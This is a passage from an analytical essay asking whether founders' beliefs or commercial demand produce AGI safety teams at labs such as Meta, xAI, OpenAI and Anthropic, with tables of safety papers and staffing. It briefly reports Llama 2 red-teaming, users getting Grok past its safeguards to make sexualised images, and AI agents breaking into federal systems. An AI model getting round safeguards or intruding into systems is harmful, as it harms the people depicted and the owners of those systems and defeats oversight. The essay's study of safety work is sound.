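Meta also had more than 350 people try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They included employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks per person per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model over several rounds of attacks and retraining. On a standard test of toxic language, the share of the largest model's output that was toxic fell from about 25% before this training to almost zero afterwards.

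These effects are large, but they mostly reflect resistance to attacks that Meta's testers thought of. An attacker with more time, or someone who retrained the model after downloading it, could get past its safeguards more often. This was a realistic possibility because Meta let people download and modify Llama 2.

The testers looked for some catastrophic uses, including help with biological and nuclear weapons, but did not study whether a more advanced model might pursue its own goals. The paper is also credited to Meta's generative AI group, which built products, and not to FAIR alone.

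Llama 2 therefore came from a product team using the same methods as an AGI safety team. The team had named staff, management support and a far bigger budget for human comparisons than the backflip researchers had, but it had no agenda for systems well beyond those of the day. The difference matters most for tasks that people can't judge, which DeepMind's 2018 agenda also covered. Meta's raters could usually tell which of two chat answers was better, and a chatbot company doesn't need to solve that problem until its product does work that its raters can't check.

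### The end of Meta's Responsible AI team

While Meta was expanding safety work on its products, it was closing the separate teams that had done such work before. Its Responsible AI team had studied bias in the company's models. In June 2022, Meta moved the team into its Social Impact group (Meta, 2022), which made tools for charities, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. At the same time, it handed much of its applied AI work to product groups. The company said a central AI organisation had some advantages but made it harder to integrate research into products.

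That September Meta closed another team, Responsible Innovation, which considered the possible harms of the company's products. Taylor (2022) noted in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that a vice-president had praised the team only a year earlier. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members went to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. A spokesman said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

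Meta may have been right that researchers can do more good inside a product team. A researcher who works with the engineers can change a model before its release, while a separate team may only write a report about it afterwards. But the move also put researchers under managers who had a product to ship, which makes it harder to defend projects that would delay the product or have no use in it.

The break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team is mixed evidence for the view that commercial demand creates safety teams. Meta kept the team's members, continued to fund safety work, and moved them to where it expected to need them. But growing demand for chatbots led the company to dissolve a dedicated team, and anyone who holds this view would have to explain why the same pressure should create one elsewhere. Responsible AI was also not an AGI safety team, so its end is weak evidence about Meta's interest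 in AGI safety.

### Have the product companies caught up?

If general chatbots create demand for AGI safety research, companies that sell them should have caught up with the early teams by 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most useful count of this research. The count extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, and covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes papers on making models more capable or reducing their factual errors.

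| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta published no safety research in 2023 and has published some every year since, but its total is less than a quarter of Google DeepMind's and a fifth of Anthropic's. A low output of other research doesn't explain the gap. Strauss and colleagues counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, crediting each company in proportion to its share of the authors. Meta and OpenAI each had 64 and Anthropic had 62. The researchers did not search Meta's own website, so Meta's real number is probably higher.

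The four companies in the last row are even harder to explain on this account, because all of them offer general chatbots and none has a paper on the list. Z.ai, a Chinese company, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work on filters and on stopping users from bypassing its safeguards. One would expect this if products create demand for product safety and little else.

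Google can't be judged separately from DeepMind, because Google DeepMind's 40 papers may include work by former Brain researchers. Google did gain a leading position in AGI safety research, but by owning DeepMind, which already had a safety team.

Microsoft is missing from the institute's count, but a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025) gave it 1% for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities come soon and safety is difficult. Google DeepMind scored 26% and Anthropic 14%, but OpenAI scored zero, so this measure doesn't track whether a company does safety research. In the Georgetown figures, which are more informative, Microsoft is one of the most productive companies under a broad definition of AI safety. This suggests that it does plenty of the work its products require, but no comparable count shows how much of that work concerns advanced AI.

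Published papers are an imperfect measure. A product team has little reason to publish its filters, and Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies were keeping more research to themselves. They also found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses and business problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Just six, after adjusting for authorship, concerned persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users. These findings fit neither account well. If customers' needs decided what companies published, there should be far more papers on these subjects, some of which had already led to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid publishing evidence that could be used against them, and that ideas about existential risk have also shaped what their researchers study. Demand may therefore affect both what companies investigate and what they are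 willing to reveal.

Staff numbers would avoid some of these problems, but few companies publish them. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The estimate did not cover Meta or Microsoft.

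OpenAI's safety staff had grown about a hundredfold, from two in mid-2017 to about 200. Commercial success must explain much of this, since a non-profit living on donations could not have paid that many people. But the share of safety staff across the four companies, 3.4%, is about the same as OpenAI's in 2017, when it had no customers. The definitions surely differ, and nobody knows how many of the 373 work on filters for present products. If the figures are roughly right, revenue has paid for more safety researchers without making safety a larger part of what these companies do.

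Meta may be starting to change. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and it added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework. The institute found no strategy for existential safety but acknowledged that Meta had begun to engage with the subject. The new framework also replaced a commitment to stop development at a critical level of capability with one to continue with safeguards. FAIR never had a named team of this kind, and this one could become an AGI safety team if it lasts and publishes an agenda. But by then Meta had changed its AI leadership, and new laws in Europe and the United States were about to require more of the company, so the team is not clear evidence of what customers wanted.

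Companies have business motives for safety work besides making their products usable. A safety team can attract staff, as Lazzaro (2024) suggested when distrust of Altman seemed to be helping Anthropic recruit researchers. It can also reassure investors, protect a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or support products it expects to earn revenue from years later. Comparing the laboratories can't separate these motives from fear of AGI, because a founder with that fear is likely to attract worried employees and investors, and to expect regulation. The same laboratories would therefore have had both the fear and the business reasons to act on it.

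## Do leaders' beliefs predict safety teams at newer laboratories?

The founder-belief account grew out of two laboratories, so it needs testing on others. Several AI laboratories have opened or changed hands since 2020 under leaders whose views on AGI were already public. For these, the account makes predictions that could turn out wrong:

- A founder with a risk belief sets up an AGI safety team early, before the first product or at about the same time.
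- An unworried founder doesn't set one up unless customers or governments ask for it.
- When a worried leader replaces an unworried one, a team appears or grows.
- A team lasts as long as a worried leader stays in control.

These cases are less independent than they look. Amodei, Sutskever and Musk came from OpenAI, Suleyman from DeepMind and LeCun from FAIR. Starting a safety team had also become much easier by 2021, when a founder could hire people with years of experience in the field and many investors had heard of it. A team at a new laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of its leaders' conviction than DeepMind's was in 2016, and it is harder to explain why a worried founder would have no team.

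### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic fits the account best. Dario Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in early 2021. In 2017 Amodei thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic published its first papers on interpretability and on training a helpful, honest assistant in December 2021. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly for fear of speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the market, so the delay probably lost Anthropic a lot of business.

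Anthropic has a large safety staff, though its exact size is uncertain. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from Olson's March 2026 estimate leaves roughly 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

But Anthropic is a weak test of whether leaders' beliefs predict safety teams. Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team, and Olah had helped write Google Brain's safety agenda. Safety researchers who start a company will naturally hire more safety researchers. A better test is whether a founder who worries about AI safety but doesn't research it will pay others to do so.

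Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. By September, the company had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion. The founders treated safety and capability as parts of one engineering problem and planned to advance capability quickly while keeping safety ahead. They announced no separate safety team, and by the end of 2025 they had published no research agenda and sold nothing.

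Safe Superintelligence therefore fails at least one of the four tests for an AGI safety team because it has no published agenda, although few founders have worried more openly than Sutskever. Perhaps everyone there works on safety, but outsiders can't check this, at Safe Superintelligence or at any other company that calls its whole staff a safety team. Sutskever has moved a little towards learning from how AI is used. In a November 2025 interview, he said he now cared more about releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it can do.

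### xAI

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is the most important of the new cases. He had warned about AGI for a decade, and he controlled the company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. In March 2023, the month he registered the company, he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) quotes him still warning in court that AI "could kill us all".

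The Microsoft comparison suggests that leaders' beliefs predict safety teams only when the leaders are founders who control the budget and think the work is urgent. Musk meets both conditions, so even this narrower claim predicts an early, well-staffed safety team at xAI.

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, four months after the company's public launch. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three people, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that drew on former employees and internal documents. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. That work is mainly protection against misuse, so the team may not have been studying how an advanced AI could act against its makers'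 intentions.

In October 2026, former manager Devin Kim told the New York City Council that three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there, as BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports. Kim is suing the company and has reason to make it look bad, but his figure agrees with the Post's and Olson's. The three may share some sources. But a much larger team would probably have left traces, and the Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from xAI between 2023 and May 2026.

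xAI then lost most of the people in charge of safety. Siddiqui and colleagues report that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, followed in February 2026, by which time half of the 12 founders had gone. Christian Szegedy, another founder who left, had worked on adversarial examples at Google, so xAI had employed people who knew something about safety research.

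The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff that xAI would have four core areas: the chatbot, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents. Safety was not one of them. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as saying that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

### Why Musk's fear did not produce a team

Kim's lawsuit offers an explanation that partly excuses Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions, rejected Kim's proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, Musk's belief in safety testing did not guide Ba's decisions, which is a risk at any laboratory where the founder leaves hiring to somebody else.

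However, Musk was closely involved in xAI that year. After leaving his government post in May, he was constantly at its offices and sometimes slept there. He promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people talked to Grok. Given this involvement, he could have found out how many people worked on safety.

Another possibility is that Musk didn't think a team was the way to make AI safe. He argued in 2023 that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy, and he set out to make Grok "maximally truth-seeking". Someone who believes this may see restrictions on a model as dangerous. According to The Decoder's article *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk wanted a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. The same person said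 the company had "zero safety whatsoever", which is an exaggeration if two or three people were working on safety.

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested a less flattering reason. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), the lawyer implied that Musk's concerns grew sharper "whenever someone else had the wheel". The lawyer was paid to discredit Musk, but the emails from 2015 and 2016 partly support the suggestion. They are largely about the fear that Google and DeepMind would win, which is more a reason to move quickly than to do safety research.

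A defender of the account could argue that it is too early to judge xAI, which was less than three years old at the end of 2025, because DeepMind took five or six years to make its first safety hires with a known date. But DeepMind had no chatbot in public use during those years, and in 2010 it could not have recruited from an established field.

Commercial demand also seems to have given xAI little reason to strengthen its safeguards. In January 2026 users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million such images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Grok climbed into the top ten free iPhone apps, and its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. The controversy itself may account for some of the rise, but the weak safeguards do not appear to have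 reduced demand. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff. One advertised job was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which is responsible-AI work. By then SpaceX had bought xAI and turned it into its AI arm, SpaceXAI, which Musk later said would be renamed SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company advertised its next models as more cautious, as the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) indicates. These improvements came after public pressure, so they are weak evidence of what Musk believes.

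### LeCun's company

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company in Paris. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, before it had a product. He still held that engineers would make AI safe by designing it well, and his research plan describes how he thinks they could do it.

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a world model, meaning a learned simulation that predicts what will follow from an action. Before acting, the machine compares possible plans and chooses the one with the lowest total cost,

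total cost = *T* + *G*,

where *T* measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task and *G* is a penalty for breaking built-in limits, which LeCun calls guardrails. Suppose a kitchen robot can pass someone a knife quickly, with *T* = 1 and *G* = 10 because a person is standing close to the blade, or slowly, with *T* = 3 and *G* = 0. The totals are 11 and 3, so it moves slowly.

This is a real safety method, and it doesn't require the machine to learn good habits from examples. But if the world model fails to detect the person, it predicts *G* = 0 for the fast movement, so the total is 1 and the robot swings the knife. The design also protects people only from harms that somebody thought to include in *G*, which was Russell's main objection to LeCun in 2019.

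Advanced Machine Intelligence promises controllable and safe AI but has no publicly known AGI safety team. The account predicts this for an unworried founder like LeCun, though the company is so young and small that a worried founder might not have a team yet either. Sutskever, at Safe Superintelligence, disagrees with LeCun about almost everything to do with AGI risk, yet both made safety part of the general design work instead of giving it to a separate group. A founder's beliefs may therefore be a better predictor of how much they talk about safety than of how they organise it.

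### Changes of leader at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Facebook and Microsoft each replaced their AI leaders while changing much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a leader's beliefs. Otherwise, a change of leader should be a better test than a comparison between laboratories, since much of a laboratory's staff, money and culture would stay the same.

Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. Dean, who had called the AI apocalypse made up, became Google's chief scientist. A month later, Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Amodei, Sutskever and Suleyman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. DeepMind's safety team continued after the merger and grew. In an August 2024 summary of its work, Shah and his colleagues reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another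 37% since the start of 2024. These increases made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023.

This fits the prediction, but the merger brought Google's AI researchers a worried leader and an existing safety team together, so it can't show that a worried leader would have created a safety team. Google was also hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, released five months earlier, so it needed more people of every kind and had a new reason to find out what its models might do.

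Microsoft hired Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems with limited autonomy that stay under human control. The next month he said that Microsoft would abandon a system that threatened to escape control. Like xAI, Microsoft already had a product, having sold AI assistants for years.

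Suleyman's promise is stronger than anything Horvitz offered in 2015, and on this account a sizeable safety group should follow. Microsoft has not disclosed how many people in the new team work on control, so the prediction remains untested. Even a large group would be ambiguous evidence, because Microsoft acquired a worried leader and the aim of building AGI within the same two years, and either could explain the group's size. A revised agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 had freed the company to pursue AGI by itself.

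Meta's change went further. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and LeCun left by the end of the year. That March, Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The paper treats losing control of AI as a danger to national security. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation in October, including some at FAIR. By mid-2026 it had the new safety team that it told the Future of Life Institute about.

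FAIR had no such team under LeCun in the 2010s, so on timing alone this case most clearly fits the prediction about new leaders. But Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, and his tone had changed. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday irresponsible, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". New laws were also about to require more of Meta, and it had started trying to build superintelligence. Any of these changes could have led Meta to create the team even without Wang.

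### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI is a test case for whether a founder's belief sustains a safety team. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team, that it never received its 20%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, estimated that about half of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers had left. In October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness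 team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. It closed a small mission alignment team in February 2026.

Altman ran OpenAI throughout this period, apart from a few days in November 2023 when its board removed him. He had called superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity, and he signed the statement on extinction a year before the Superalignment team ended, but his stated belief did not protect the team. The personal conflict matters too, since Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and would probably have found it hard to stay whatever either man thought about safety.

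But OpenAI continued to do safety research. It moved many of the remaining people to other teams, kept a preparedness group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and gave a board committee the power to delay a release. It published more safety papers in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, and by March 2026 it had far more safety staff. It lost a separate group with its own leaders, a long-term goal and a claim to a fixed share of the computers. The new arrangement may suit present models better, but it leaves fewer people whose only job is to think about systems nobody has built yet.

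Safety researchers also leave companies whose founders clearly fear AI's risks. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would be ahead.

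That October, the New York City Council invited three whistleblowers, formerly of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to a hearing on AI risks (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). All three laboratories had founders who worried about those risks. The whistleblowers' past employment there doesn't mean these laboratories treated safety worse than others did. They attract more people who care about safety and could be disappointed, while a company that hires no safety researchers has none who could resign.

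### The White House deadline

By the end of 2026, even the existence of a safety team will be weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 3 December, the signers gave themselves until the end of the month to set up internal teams to oversee the safety of their models and to engage outside auditors, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

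Companies will therefore have internal safety teams whether or not their leaders expect a catastrophe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has criticised predictions of AI doom for years, yet his company made the same promise as Anthropic. Microsoft did not sign, although Suleyman has said more about the danger than most signatories.

The commitments are also modest. They remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies must have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. AI agents had already broken into the systems of several federal agencies, among others, in the months before Chen wrote. Nothing published sets the size of a safety team, so a company with two or three people on safety could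 say it already has one. At the New York hearing on xAI, the Council's speaker used Grok to make a sexualised picture of herself within seconds, and the company's representative answered that its safety team could look into it.

Three other measures would reveal more about a leader's priorities, because each one costs the company something.

According to Kim's figures, 1.5% of xAI's technical staff worked on safety. Olson estimated an average of 3.4% of all staff at the four companies. xAI's share of all staff would be below 1.5%, because it also employed hundreds of people to label Grok's answers. The share is easy to inflate by counting everyone who works on content filters, so a useful figure would separate those people from researchers who study more advanced systems.

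Safety teams need computing power because they can't test methods for controlling large models without running them. OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If a company's total doubles every year, that fixed amount is only 2.5% of the total after three years (20% ÷ 2³). A share of current computing power, reported every year, would be much harder to dilute.

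**Power to delay a release** is the most informative of the three if those who hold it have used it when a delay was expensive. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is good evidence of this kind, although management, not a safety team, made it. OpenAI's board committee has the formal power, but if it approves every model, outsiders can't tell whether the models were safe or the committee was reluctant to delay them. Companies would therefore also have to publish what their safety staff recommended.

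No company publishes all three figures in comparable form, so the outcomes below are still based mainly on known teams and staff numbers.

| Laboratory | Leader's stated belief | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: catastrophe a serious possibility | Early team, before products | Safety research from 2021, product in 2023 | Yes, but safety researchers founded it |
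| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever: superintelligence could be disastrous | Early team | Whole company described as safety work; no separate team announced | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk: AI could kill everyone | Early team | Two or three people in 2025, two years after the first product | No |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | LeCun: good engineering is enough | No team | None known | Yes, but the company is very young |
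| Google after the 2023 merger | Hassabis, worried, replaced Dean, unworried | Team grows | DeepMind's team almost doubled by August 2024 | Yes, but the team already existed |
| Microsoft under Suleyman | Worried | New team | Public promises; number of safety staff unknown | Untested |
| Meta after LeCun | Wang, worried, replaced LeCun, unworried | New team | Team reported in 2026 | Yes, but laws and aims changed too |
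| OpenAI since 2023 | Altman: worried | Teams last | Three teams closed, total safety staff grew | Partly |
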